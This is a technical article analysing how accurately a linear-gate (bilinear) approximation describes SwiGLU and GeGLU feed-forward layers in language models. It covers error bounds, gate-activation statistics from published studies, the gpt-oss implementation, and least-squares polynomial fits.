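These shares are of the mean square, which includes the square of the mean output. The fraction of variance unexplained divides by the variance instead, and it can make the approximation look much worse. Suppose the two-input neuron receives only (3, 3) and (−3, −3), each half of the time. The mean square of its output is 36.8, of which the approximation keeps 20.25, or 55%. But the approximation gives the mean output, 4.5, at both inputs, so it leaves 100% of the variance unexplained. The two measures agree if z and q are independent and q has mean zero, because the mean output is then zero. Under those conditions, the fractions unexplained for the SwiGLU neurons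 in the table are 13%, 30% and 43%.

### Why the one-half bound can fail for a layer

A layer sums the outputs of thousands of neurons, whose even parts can cancel while their odd parts reinforce each other, or the reverse. For example, a layer can contain one neuron with rows w_g and w_u and output column w_d, and a second neuron with the same output column.

If the second neuron has rows −w_g and −w_u, its output at x equals the first neuron's output at −x. The odd parts cancel, so the pair computes (w_g·x)(w_u·x)w_d exactly. The linear-gate approximation has no error for this pair, however large the input is.

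*Transformers trained on proteins can learn to attend to Euclidean distance* (Ellmen, Schneider et al., 2025) proves that SwiGLU(x) + SwiGLU(−x) = x² in the special case where a single input x serves as both gate and up value. The paper studies how transformers could process three-dimensional coordinates, and a layer that can square its inputs exactly would make squared distances easier to compute. The result shows that gated layers can represent such functions, but not that trained language models contain these pairs of neurons.

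If the second neuron has rows −w_g and w_u instead, the even parts cancel. The pair then computes h(w_g·x)(w_u·x)w_d, which is odd, and the linear-gate approximation is zero at every input. The approximation therefore captures none of the pair's mean square, even though it captures at least half for each neuron on its own.

The share that a whole layer keeps can thus lie anywhere between 0% and 100%. If the even parts of different neurons were uncorrelated, and the odd parts were too, their mean squares would add and the one-half bound would also hold for the layer. Neurons with independent random output weights satisfy this on average. Training need not preserve that independence, so the share in a trained layer has to be measured.

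The same cancellations limit what we can learn about a layer from its bilinear tensor. Flipping the signs of both w_g and w_u for one neuron leaves the linear-gate approximation unchanged but reverses that neuron's odd part. In the two-input example, the neuron would then respond strongly at (−3, −3) and weakly at (3, 3). With d_ff neurons, there are 2^(d_ff) ways to choose these signs, and the resulting layers all have the same bilinear tensor but generally compute different functions. The average of their outputs at any given x is exactly the linear-gate approximation, because each neuron's odd part appears equally often with either sign.

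### Strong directions in the two layers

In a bilinear layer, the eigenvectors of Q with the largest eigenvalues are the input directions that most strongly affect the output along u. guydar asked how much of this analysis carries over to a SwiGLU layer with the same weights, and compared the two layers by strength, the post's term for the size of the output divided by the squared length of the input. A bilinear layer's strength depends only on the direction of x, and its maximum along u is the largest absolute eigenvalue of Q. A SwiGLU layer's strength also depends on the length of x and differs between x and −x.

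To prove that x or −x keeps at least half of its bilinear strength when the input is very large, guydar multiplies x by a growing number α. Each neuron's sigmoid(αw_g·x) tends to 1 (an open gate) if w_g·x is positive and to 0 (a shut gate) if it is negative. The SwiGLU output divided by α² therefore tends to the sum of the bilinear contributions from the neurons with open gates. At −αx, the open gates are exactly the ones that were shut at αx. The two partial sums add up to the full bilinear output, so at least one of them must be at least half as large. If x is exactly perpendicular to some gate row, that neuron's gate neither opens nor shuts, so guydar moves x by a tiny amount.

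The even-part identity gives the same result without letting the input grow. Along an output direction u,

uᵀf(x) + uᵀf(−x) = xᵀQx

If two numbers add up to xᵀQx, at least one of them has the same sign as xᵀQx and at least half its magnitude. The triangle inequality similarly implies that the longer of the full output vectors f(x) and f(−x) is at least half as long as the bilinear output. Both statements hold at every input length, including the fixed length that RMSNorm imposes before applying its learned scales. They also hold when gate rows are perpendicular to x, because those neurons output zero in both layers.

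For the two-input neuron, Q has the eigenvector (1, 1)/√2 with eigenvalue 0.5. The strengths in the SwiGLU layer are as follows.

| x | Strength at x | Strength at −x |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.262 | 0.238 |
| (1, 1) | 0.366 | 0.134 |
| (3, 3) | 0.476 | 0.024 |

The two strengths add up to 0.5 in each row, so at least one of them is always 0.25 or more. Both are close to 0.25 for small inputs, while for large inputs one of them makes up nearly all of the 0.5. An analyst can't tell from the eigenvector which sign is stronger, because xᵀQx is the same at x and −x, and so has to evaluate the SwiGLU layer at both. The model may rarely or never produce inputs with the stronger sign, in which case the guaranteed minimum of 0.25 has little practical value.

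As guydar points out, the SwiGLU layer's nonlinearity may also create directions that are stronger than any in the bilinear layer. The pair of neurons whose even parts cancel is an extreme case. With w_g = (1, 0) and w_u = (0, 1), the pair has Q = 0, so every direction has zero strength in the bilinear layer, but the SwiGLU layer has a strength of 0.45 at (3, 3). The leading eigenvectors therefore identify some directions with a guaranteed effect on the SwiGLU layer, but they may miss other strong directions.

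### Biases and normalisation

Shazeer's general definitions of SwiGLU and GeGLU include a bias for each branch, but the versions for transformers omit the biases. The Qwen, Llama and Gemma layers examined in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* have no biases either, so the identity holds for them.

A gate bias breaks the identity because the gate values at x and −x are no longer negatives of each other. With a gate bias of 1, the two-input neuron has gate values of 4 at (3, 3) and −2 at (−3, −3). Its outputs at these points are 11.78 and 0.72, which average 6.25, while ½(w_g·x)(w_u·x) is still 4.5. A bias c on the up branch alone adds ½c·h(z) to the neuron's even part, and this term is not quadratic in x. A bias after the down projection is harmless because it only adds a constant, which can be subtracted.

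Appending a constant 1 to the input, as Pearce and colleagues do for bilinear layers, formally restores the identity for a SwiGLU layer with gate and up biases. But the sign flip must also apply to the appended 1, so the identity relates an input ending in 1 to one ending in −1, which the layer never receives. The results for symmetric inputs do not apply, because the last coordinate is always 1.

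The identity still holds with normalisation before the layer. RMSNorm without a bias is an odd function, so replacing the raw stream vector h by −h also replaces x by −x. Normalisation after the layer, as in Gemma 4 and OLMo 2, breaks the identity for the final output because it generally divides f(x) and f(−x) by different numbers, but the identity still holds for the output before that step. In a mixture of experts, it holds for each bias-free expert, but the router may send x and −x to different experts.

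### The case of gpt-oss

The open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b have several features that break the identity. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes their SwiGLU implementation as "unconventional, including clamping and a residual connection". The gpt-oss code on Hugging Face shows the details. Before the down projection, each neuron in an expert computes

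(q + 1)·z·sigmoid(1.702z)

where z and q are the gate and up values. All the projections have biases. The code also limits z to at most 7, with no lower limit, and q to between −7 and 7.

The factor 1.702 does no harm, because Swish_β(z) − Swish_β(−z) = z for every β. The added 1 does break the identity. Even without biases and limits, the neuron's output contains z·sigmoid(1.702z) on its own, without the factor q. The even part is then

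½zq + ½z·tanh(0.851z)

At z = q = 3 this is 5.98, compared with 4.5 from the bilinear term alone. The added 1 also contributes ½z to the odd part, so near zero the neuron is approximately linear in x rather than bilinear. The neuron's second-order Taylor expansion is ½z + ½zq + 0.4255z². An interaction matrix built only from the products of gate and up rows would omit the z² term, which pairs each gate row with itself.

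The upper limit on z breaks the identity for |z| above 7. The gate outputs about 7 for large positive z and about zero for large negative z, so the two outputs differ by about 7 instead of |z|. The limit on q is symmetric and preserves the split into even and odd parts, but the product zq is no longer bilinear in x when q exceeds the limit. An analyst who applies the linear-gate approximation to gpt-oss should therefore include the biases and the added 1, and check how often inputs reach the limits.

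### Inputs that are not symmetric about zero

If a layer has no biases, the identity holds algebraically for any data, but the least-squares result and the one-half bound depend on how the data are distributed. When x and −x are not equally likely, e and o can be correlated, and another quadratic form may then fit better than the even part.

If a SwiGLU neuron's gate pre-activation always stays near 5, its output is about 4.97q, while the linear-gate approximation gives 2.5q. The error's mean square is about 25% of the output's, and doubling the approximation would remove nearly all of the error. If the pre-activation always stays near −5, the output is about −0.03q and the approximation gives −2.5q. The error's mean square is then more than 5,000 times the output's, so dropping the neuron would be far more accurate. In a layer with both kinds of neuron, the best-fitting interaction matrix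 would give them very different weights, whereas the linear-gate approximation gives each of them ½.

Subtracting the mean from the inputs does not solve the problem, because the gate still receives the original values. Inputs with a mean of zero can also be asymmetric. For example, a feature might be strongly present in a few inputs and slightly negative in all the others. For a gate that responds to this feature, the large values of z are nearly always positive, so the approximation underestimates the size of the neuron's largest outputs.

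## How large the error is in trained models

The linear-gate approximation's error depends on how far the gate pre-activations lie from zero and how large the corresponding up values are. Published measurements of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models suggest the error is substantial, but no one appears to have measured it directly in a model of this kind.

### The gate error and its bounds

For a single neuron, the error is the gate error multiplied by the up value w_u·x. The gate error has an exact formula:

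SiLU(z) − z/2 = (z/2)·tanh(z/2)

Approximating SiLU(z) by z/2 gives a gate error of (z/2)tanh(z/2). This is never negative, so z/2 never exceeds the true gate output. Since |tanh(t)| never exceeds |t| or 1, the error is at most z²/4 and at most |z|/2. The first bound is tighter only when |z| < 2. The actual error is 0.06 at |z| = 0.5, 0.76 at |z| = 2 and 2.47 at |z| = 5. For exact GELU, the gate error is z(Φ(z) − ½), which is at most z²/√(2π) and at most |z|/2.

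The error has the same size at z and −z, but the true output is smaller in magnitude when z is negative. When z is positive, the error is never more than half of the neuron's output. When z is negative, the error is (e^|z| − 1)/2 times the output, which is about 0.9 times at z = −1, 10 times at z = −3 and 74 times at z = −5.

### Open and closed gates

In saturation, the neuron either passes the full product of its gate and up values or almost nothing, while the approximation gives half of the product in both cases. If every neuron in a layer is saturated at some input x, the layer's output along a direction u is close to xᵀQ_open x, where Q_open is the interaction matrix built only from the neurons with open gates. Let Q_closed be the matrix built from the others. The linear-gate approximation gives ½xᵀQ_open x + ½xᵀQ_closed x, so its error is

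½xᵀQ_open x − ½xᵀQ_closed x

The approximation is accurate only if the closed neurons would, if open, have contributed as much as the open ones do. There is no general reason to expect this at a given input.

A saturated layer is therefore still locally bilinear, but the input determines which neurons belong to the bilinear layer. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, prove a version of this for one input coordinate that grows while the others stay fixed. The output then approaches the square of that coordinate times a fixed vector. Only neurons whose gate weight for the coordinate shares its sign contribute to this vector, so large positive and large negative values select different neurons.

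### Gate pre-activations in trained models

*nGPT* (2024), a transformer with normalised weights and activations, rescales its gate pre-activations to make use of SiLU's nonlinearity. Before rescaling, each pre-activation is the dot product of two unit vectors. For random vectors, its typical size is about 0.8/√d, or 0.012 at d = 4,096, where SiLU(z) is almost exactly z/2. Multiplying by √d brings the variance to about 1. Llama-style models don't have this rescaling, so their gate scales depend on the learned weights.

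Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Channels*, plotted the gate pre-activations of three layers in a pretrained LLaMA-2 model and found that about 70% were negative. They describe the corresponding gate outputs as close to zero. A negative pre-activation does not always give an output near zero, since SiLU(−1) is −0.27, but the imbalance matters even for moderate values because the results for symmetric inputs depend on z being negative half of the time.

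The table below extends the earlier calculation for a single SwiGLU neuron, with a normally distributed z and an independent up value with mean zero, to show how much the imbalance can matter. It compares the fraction of variance unexplained in the symmetric case with the fraction when 70% of z values are negative.

| Standard deviation of z | Half of z values negative | 70% of z values negative |
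|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 32% |
| 1 | 30% | 96% |
| 2 | 43% | 148% |

A value above 100% means the approximation is less accurate than always predicting the neuron's mean output, which is zero here. Shifting the distribution makes closed gates more common, and the approximation wrongly assigns them large outputs. Real gates may not follow a normal distribution, and neurons differ, so these figures are not estimates for LLaMA-2. But they show that the one-half bound gives little reassurance for gates like those Wu and colleagues observed.

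*Stochastic activations* (2025) provides a second measurement. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, loosely based on Llama 3, with SiLU and then switched it to ReLU with some fine-tuning. About 80% of the gate outputs were then exactly zero, meaning their pre-activations were zero or negative. The fine-tuning may have shifted some pre-activations, so the share that were zero or negative under SiLU could have been different.

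Work on encrypted inference reports ranges rather than averages, because polynomial gates are reliable only on a known interval. Li and colleagues ran calibration texts through Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B and assigned each neuron in each layer to an interval for its gate pre-activation.

| Interval for z | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-4-E2B |
|---|---|---|
| −5 to 5 | 94–96% of neurons | 87–90% of neurons |
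| −20 to 20 | 4–6% of neurons | 10–13% of neurons |
| Wider | 3 neurons, up to ±40 to ±80 | 2–5 neurons, up to ±32 |

The ranges in the table cover six calibration sets, which include multiple-choice questions, Wikipedia and web text. For a Llama neuron in the narrowest group, the gate error is at most 2.47 while z stays in the interval, compared with 40 at z = 80. Even the narrowest interval extends past SiLU's radius of convergence and well into saturation. A neuron that fills the whole interval and one that stays within ±1 fall into the same group, although the approximation is far better for the second. The group assignments also do not show how often a neuron approaches the ends of its interval.

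Studies of activation sparsity mostly report outputs near zero. *CATS* (2024) found that activations in gated layers concentrate around zero across several language models. In *ReLU² Wins* (2024), LLaMA-2's performance barely changed until the share of neurons dropped for their small outputs exceeded 70%. A small gate output can come from a pre-activation near zero, where a Taylor approximation at zero is accurate, or from a strongly negative one, where the approximation replaces a negligible contribution with a large one. These results therefore don't show that the approximation is accurate across a layer, where it may make this error for thousands of neurons at once.

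### The importance of large positive gates

If most neurons contribute little, the others must contribute most of the total. Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, measured this in SwiGLU models they had trained with 9 million and 30 million parameters. They looked at gate pre-activations above 0.88, then capped, smoothly attenuated or removed the gate's response to large positive values without retraining the models.

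| | 9M parameters | 30M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of gate pre-activations above 0.88 | 2.7% | 5.0% |
| Their share of the summed squares of gate outputs | 34% | 51% |
| Their share after multiplication by the up values | 49% | 55% |
| Loss increase with a cap | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Loss increase with smooth attenuation | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Loss increase with removal | 0.40 | 0.96 |

The linear-gate approximation also weakens the response to large positive values, by up to half, so it would probably degrade these models too. But none of the three interventions is equivalent to z/2, because z/2 also adds errors at negative values. The increase was larger in the 30-million-parameter model for every intervention, but two small models are too few to extrapolate to Llama's size.

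Models appear to learn to depend on large positive values during training, rather than needing them for the task. Ge and colleagues trained models from the start with a gate that falls back to zero at large z, and these models reached losses within about 0.1% of SwiGLU's. A trained model can therefore be sensitive to a change of gate even if a different gate would have worked equally well during training.

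*Chaos in reason* found that the mean squared gate output in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B rises towards the final layers, with qualitatively the same results in Phi-4-mini. SiLU never falls below −0.28, so a large mean square can only come from open gates. The approximation's absolute error on these gates therefore probably rises towards the final layers too. *Mitigating Quantization Errors Due to Activation Spikes in GLU-Based LLMs* (2024) found spikes in the input activations near both the first and the last layers of most gated models, but none in models without gated layers.

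### The role of the up values

Gate statistics alone cannot determine the error, because each gate error is multiplied by an up value. *SGA-Sparse* (2026) found that choosing which neurons to skip in pretrained SwiGLU models by the size of the gate output gave larger errors than choosing by the size of the up value, because it discarded neurons with small gate outputs but large up values. In Llama-3.2-3B with 85% of neurons skipped, average accuracy across a set of tasks was 9.8 percentage points higher when choosing by up value. A neuron with z = −2 and a large up value q contributes −0.24q, which may well be important, and the linear gate inflates this to −q.

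Training also appears to make large gate and up values occur together. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), a study of training with 4-bit numbers, found that the average absolute cosine of the angle between each neuron's gate row and up row rose steadily during training. The paper credits Fishman and colleagues (2024) with finding that long training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, aligns the two rows. According to *TWEO* (2025), rows that point in the same or opposite directions amplify extreme activations.

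If w_u is exactly c·w_g, the neuron's output is c·z·SiLU(z). This is close to cz² when the gate is open and close to zero when it is closed, while the approximation gives ½cz² in both cases. Alignment makes the approximation worse, even though the neuron looks simpler, close to the square of a single linear function. The error grows because the largest gate errors coincide with the largest up values. For a normal z with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the fraction of variance unexplained rises from 30% with an independent up value to 47% with a perfectly aligned one.

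### Tokens with massive activations

The clearest evidence of saturation comes from a few tokens, often the first in a text, that acquire extremely large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, 2026) traced these massive activations in Llama 2 7B to the second feed-forward layer. The second-to-last feed-forward layer cancels them. In the layers that create and cancel the large values, the researchers found that SiLU barely changed the direction or length of the vector of gate pre-activations for these tokens, measured on 1,024 sentences of web text.

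These layers therefore compute approximately W_d(W_g x ⊙ W_u x) for such tokens, which is twice the linear-gate approximation. The approximation gets the output's direction right, but the mean square of its error is 25% of the output's. This case is favourable for studying eigenvectors, because scaling by 2 does not change them.

The result does not generalise well to other models. Mao and colleagues examined six models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and found that SiLU acts roughly as the identity on these tokens in only one of them. In Llama-3.2-1B, they found that a single coordinate of the normalised input triggers the massive activations. In one example, this coordinate was 8.8 for the affected token, while all others were below 2 in absolute value. When it is very large, one neuron accounts for 99.98% of the summed squares of the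 open neurons' contributions.

Halving that neuron's contribution would remove about 200 from a massive activation, which is about 400 in this model. But the linear-gate approximation also adds half of what the closed neurons would contribute if they were open. Mao and colleagues' figure does not include this addition. In models where SiLU substantially changes the gate vector, the approximation may therefore get the output's direction wrong as well as its size.

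### Substitution tests without retraining

A direct test would replace SiLU(z) or GELU(z) with z/2 in a pretrained model, leave the weights unchanged and measure the effect. No such test appears to have been published for Llama- or Gemma-class models. Pearce and colleagues and the earlier paper *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) reduced β to zero in TinyLlama, but they trained the model during or after the change, so the reported losses include the model's recovery. Li and colleagues replaced every gate in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B without retraining, but they added a fitted polynomial to z/2.

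*How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It computed the best linear map, with a constant term, from each feed-forward layer's inputs to its outputs. One of the models was llama-160m, a small twelve-layer SwiGLU model with Llama's architecture. On Wikipedia text, the linear map explained between 37% and 98% of the output variance across the layers, with 96% in the first layer.

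If a linear map explains much of a layer's variance, the linear-gate approximation may fit that layer poorly. A linear function is odd, and the approximation discards the odd part of the layer. If inputs are distributed symmetrically about zero, the approximation therefore leaves unexplained at least the fraction of variance that the linear map explains. For llama-160m's first layer, that would be at least 96%. Real inputs are not symmetric, and a quadratic form can approximate a linear function when the inputs stay on one side of zero, so the true figure may be lower. In two of the other highly linear layers, a few output directions account for most of the variance, possibly because of a handful of unusual tokens.

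Whipp also trained a rank-16 bilinear term on top of the linear map. It typically explained less than one additional percentage point of the variance across the 36 layers of three models, and at most about 8 points in llama-160m. By comparison, the linear-gate approximation of a llama-160m layer sums 3,072 products, one for each neuron. The result is therefore evidence against using a few products to describe what the linear map misses, but it does not measure the accuracy of the full bilinear term.

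In two layers of the larger TinyLlama-1.1B, the best linear map explained only 4–7% of the variance. Yet replacing a single layer with one of Whipp's fitted substitutes raised perplexity (e to the power of the average next-token loss) by only 2.9 to 5.1 from a baseline of 19.8, a loss increase of 0.14 to 0.23. A modest loss increase from replacing one layer is therefore weak evidence that an approximation is accurate, since a very poor approximation can produce the same result.

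### What a sound test would report

The simplest measurement is the fraction of each layer's output variance on ordinary text that the approximation leaves unexplained, which one can compute from the layer's outputs at x and −x. A uniform scale error does not affect eigenvectors, so the test should also report the error after multiplying the approximation by the constant that fits best. This rescaling would remove the error if the approximation were half the correct size everywhere, but not if it pointed in the wrong direction.

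An overall figure for variance explained can hide large differences between output coordinates. In one layer of GPT-2, Whipp's linear map explained 99.6% of the total variance but only 16% for the median coordinate, because one direction accounted for most of the total. Reporting the median as well as the total would show such differences.

Each layer's result should be compared with at least two baselines, the mean output and the best linear map. The mean output leaves 100% of the variance unexplained by definition, so an approximation that leaves more than that is worse than a constant. The best linear map shows whether the quadratic form captures anything a linear one misses. This map should be solved for exactly, as Whipp did, because a version trained for 3,000 steps explained only about 25% of the variance in an early GPT-2 layer, where the exact solution explained 95%.

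The effect on next-token loss has to be measured separately, because output error predicts it poorly. Replacing the first layer of llama-160m with the best linear map raised perplexity by 76, despite the 96% fit. Adding the small bilinear term reduced the increase to 43, while improving the fit by only 0.2 percentage points. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) replaced one feed-forward layer at a time in GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium with a fitted linear map and recorded the change in perplexity. In layers 2 to 15 of GPT-2 Medium, the increase was 1.6–2.5%. The same procedure can be used on SwiGLU models, but the numbers do not carry over, because GPT-2's feed-forward layers have no separate up projection.

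The test should replace single layers as well as all layers at once, since neither result determines the other. Small errors can accumulate through the network when every layer is replaced, whereas later layers may partly compensate for the error from a single replaced layer. But replacing one layer can also do more damage than replacing all of them. In Llama 2 7B, halving the output of only the layer that creates the massive activations, or only the layer that cancels them, would leave a large remainder in the residual stream, while halving both might let them cancel as before.

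Average errors should also be accompanied by results for rare cases. The error could be broken down by whether a token has massive activations and by the size of each neuron's gate pre-activation. Ahmad and colleagues found that one or two neurons carried more than half of the true-or-false verdict in each of the four models they tested. An error in such a neuron would hardly affect the layer's total variance but could change the answer. Ahmad and colleagues also show that replacing a neuron's output with its average removes a different amount of signal from each prompt, so the mean-output baseline should be reported as a distribution over prompts.

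Li and colleagues scored the original and altered models on the same text windows, which removes differences in difficulty between texts. One rival polynomial gate produced invalid results on 103 of 368 Wikipedia windows in Gemma-4-E2B. Such failures must be counted, because an average over the remaining windows would have excluded the inputs on which the approximation failed.

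## Least-squares polynomials in place of the Taylor series

A Taylor series matches a function's value and derivatives at a single point. A least-squares fit chooses the polynomial of a given degree with the smallest mean squared error over a distribution of inputs. The two can differ a lot. If a SiLU gate's pre-activation is normally distributed with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, the tangent line has slope 0.5 at zero and 0.07 at −1, while the least-squares line has slope 0.18. RMSNorm keeps the layer's inputs away from zero, so average error is the more natural quantity to minimize, but the fit then depends on an input distribution that can't be determined from the weights alone.

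### Belrose and Rigg's method

*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, by Nora Belrose and Alice Rigg of EleutherAI, shows how to compute least-squares polynomials from a layer's weights when the inputs are Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. The Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, so it adds the fewest further assumptions. Belrose and Rigg wanted features of the model itself, whereas sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of features from recorded activations, may partly pick up features of the data.

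Their derivation starts with an ordinary layer, W₂φ(W₁x + b₁), where φ is the activation function. The coefficients of the best linear fit depend on the covariance between the layer's output and its input. Each pre-activation y is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables plus a constant, so y and any input coordinate xⱼ are jointly Gaussian, and Stein's lemma applies:

Cov(φ(y), xⱼ) = Cov(y, xⱼ)·E[φ′(y)]

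Here E denotes the average over inputs. The best linear fit therefore replaces each neuron with a linear unit whose slope is the average slope of the neuron's activation function. This average is a one-dimensional integral. Belrose and Rigg give exact formulas for it when φ is ReLU or GELU, and recommend numerical integration for other functions.

For a quadratic fit, they treat every product xⱼxₖ as an additional input and solve the same regression problem. This requires averages such as E[φ(y)xⱼxₖ], which involve three correlated variables. Their main theorem reduces these to one-dimensional integrals. It writes each xᵢ as αᵢ + βᵢy + εᵢ, where αᵢ + βᵢy is the best linear prediction of xᵢ from y and the remainder εᵢ is independent of y. Multiplying out gives, for two factors,

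E[φ(y)x₁x₂] = β₁β₂E[φ(y)y²] + (α₁β₂ + α₂β₁)E[φ(y)y] + (α₁α₂ + Cov(ε₁, ε₂))E[φ(y)]

The paper prints the last coefficient as the product α₁α₂Cov(ε₁, ε₂), which is a misprint, since its own derivation leads to the sum.

The method extends easily to gated layers. A gated neuron outputs σ(z)q, where z is the gate pre-activation and q, the up value, is one more Gaussian factor. The linear fit requires E[σ(z)q·xⱼ] and the quadratic fit requires E[σ(z)q·xⱼxₖ], both of which the theorem covers.

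### The average Hessian of a gated layer

Hermite polynomials give the quadratic fit in a form that is easier to compare with the Taylor series. When the input is Gaussian, each Hermite polynomial is uncorrelated with every polynomial of lower degree. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that cutting off a function's Hermite expansion gives its best low-degree approximation in mean squared error. A lemma in *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area* (2026) shows that each coefficient of this expansion is, up to a fixed factor, the average of the corresponding derivative. The lemma assumes bounded derivatives, but the integration by parts behind it also works for a gated layer, because the layer's derivatives grow no faster than a polynomial.

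Let F(x) = uᵀf(x) be the layer's output along a direction u. After a change of variables from the standard Gaussian to one with mean μ and covariance Σ, the best quadratic is

F(x) ≈ E[F] + E[∇F]ᵀ(x − μ) + ½(x − μ)ᵀE[H](x − μ) − ½tr(E[H]Σ)

where ∇F is the gradient, H is the Hessian and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A second-order Taylor expansion about μ has the same form, except that it uses the derivatives at μ instead of their averages and has no trace term. If the covariance shrinks to zero, the averages become the values at μ, and the fit turns into the Taylor expansion.

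Averaging the Hessian of a gated layer leaves only two unknown numbers per neuron:

½E[H] = Σₙ cₙ[½aₙ(w_g,n w_u,nᵀ + w_u,n w_g,nᵀ) + ½bₙ w_g,n w_g,nᵀ]

aₙ = E[σ′(w_g,n·x)] and bₙ = E[σ″(w_g,n·x)(w_u,n·x)]

Suppose first that μ = 0, so x and −x are equally likely. For SiLU and GELU, σ′(z) + σ′(−z) = 1, so aₙ = ½. The curvature σ″ is the same at z and −z while the up value changes sign, so bₙ = 0. For any covariance, the second-order part is then ½xᵀQx, which is the linear-gate approximation. This agrees with the optimality result for symmetric inputs. The full fit also has a linear term, which the Taylor series at zero lacks. For a SwiGLU neuron with independent standard normal z and q, this term is about 0.21q, and it reduces the unexplained fraction of the variance from 30% to 18%.

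A non-zero mean changes both numbers. The weight aₙ becomes the neuron's average gate slope, which is generally lower for neurons whose gates are usually shut. Applying Stein's lemma to bₙ gives

bₙ = E[q]E[σ″(z)] + Cov(z, q)E[σ‴(z)]

so the fit pairs the gate row with itself if the up value has a non-zero mean or is correlated with the gate pre-activation. (At μ = 0 the correlation has no effect, because E[σ‴(z)] is zero.)

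Arefin, Heidari and colleagues (2026), in *CP-MLPs*, a study of how many neurons different layer types need to represent a given polynomial, call a product of a row with itself tied and a product of two separate rows untied. Here the tied and untied terms share the gate row, so they combine into a single product:

(w_g·x)(v·x), with v = a·w_u + ½b·w_g

The second-order part of the fit is therefore still a bilinear layer with the same number of neurons and the same gate rows, but different up rows. The difference-of-squares identity that Arefin and colleagues use implies that one such product adds at most one positive and one negative eigenvalue to the interaction matrix, and the extra term can shift the balance between the two.

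### A neuron whose gate is usually shut

In this example, a SwiGLU neuron's gate pre-activation is normal with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, so it is negative for 84% of inputs. The up value is independent of the gate and normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Numerical integration gives a = 0.178 and b = 0.268. The table compares three quadratic approximations of this neuron.

| | Linear gate, z/2 | Taylor expansion about the mean input | Least-squares quadratic |
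|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of gate times up | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Coefficient of gate squared | 0 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Variance unexplained | 357% | 55% | 28% |

Expanding about the mean avoids the linear gate's large errors on shut gates but underestimates the slope, because it doesn't account for the minority of inputs that open the gate. Without the gate-squared term, the least-squares fit would leave 50% of the variance unexplained.

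The least-squares fit also changes the neuron's eigenvalues. If its gate and up rows are perpendicular and of length 1, the eigenvalues are 0.25 and −0.25 with the linear gate, and 0.18 and −0.04 with the least-squares fit. On average over the inputs it receives, the neuron's effect is therefore mostly positive, not evenly balanced between positive and negative as it appears with the linear gate.

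Least squares also improves on the linear gate when the up value has mean zero and is independent of the gate. This is the case used earlier to illustrate the 70% of negative gate pre-activations in LLaMA-2. Here b is zero, so the improvement comes from the slope and the linear term.

| Standard deviation of z | Half negative: linear gate | Half negative: least squares | 70% negative: linear gate | 70% negative: least squares |
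|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 9% | 32% | 13% |
| 1 | 30% | 18% | 96% | 35% |
| 2 | 43% | 22% | 148% | 47% |

For these distributions, no quadratic can have a lower error than the least-squares columns show. When the standard deviation is 2 and the gates are mostly negative, even the best quadratic leaves nearly half of the neuron's variance unexplained, though the error for a whole layer could again be higher or lower than for its single neurons.

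### The MNIST experiment

Belrose and Rigg tested their fits on an image classifier, so the results are not direct evidence about language models or gated layers. They trained a network with one hidden ReLU layer on MNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. They chose MNIST because a mixture of Gaussians, one for each digit class, imitates it so well that people find it hard to tell the mixture's samples from real digits.

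By the end of training, the quadratic fit explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. This was measured on samples from the mixture, whose means and covariances match those of the MNIST classes, so it does not show how well the quadratic approximates the network on inputs that violate its assumptions. The fit was also only partly analytic, because an exact solution for the mixture required too much computation. Belrose and Rigg instead computed the quadratic for a standard Gaussian and then adjusted its coefficients by gradient descent on mixture samples.

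Belrose and Rigg also tracked the linear and quadratic fits during training. Both became more accurate in the first few hundred steps. Between 500 and 1,000 steps, the linear fit's error began to rise sharply, and it kept rising until about step 4,000, while the quadratic fit's error stayed nearly constant. They interpret this as a phase in which the network learns to use second-order statistics of the images. The early improvement disappeared when they compared the fits with the network by KL divergence, which measures the difference between predicted class probabilities.

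In a much longer run, the top eigenvector for the digit 3 was easiest to recognise between steps 4,096 and 16,384, after which the network began to overfit. Belrose and Rigg label the images from this run with what appear to be fractions of variance unexplained, rising from 0.01 at step 1,024 to 0.20 at step 262,144. If the labels refer to the quadratic fit, which is unclear, its accuracy fell well below 95% with longer training.

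An intervention provides the strongest evidence that the fits describe the network itself. Belrose and Rigg computed the singular value decomposition of the linear fit's coefficients, which gives ten input directions ordered by their effect on the outputs. They then projected the leading directions out of every test image. The network's accuracy fell in step with that of both fits. It was below 50% after they removed four directions and close to chance after they removed all ten, although people could still read the digits and 774 of the 784 input dimensions remained. This shows that the network depends on directions found in the linear fit. The experiment does not show the same for the quadratic fit's eigenvectors, because Belrose and Rigg did not use them to choose the directions.

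### Cost at the width of a language model

A general least-squares quadratic in d inputs has d(d + 1)/2 second-order features. For MNIST, with d = 784, this gives 307,720 features and a covariance matrix with about 95 billion entries. Solving the regression takes time proportional to the cube of the number of features, which Belrose and Rigg give as O(d⁶). At d = 4,096 there are 8.4 million features. The covariance matrix would take up about 280 terabytes in 32-bit precision, and the regression would take about 20,000 times as much computation as for MNIST.

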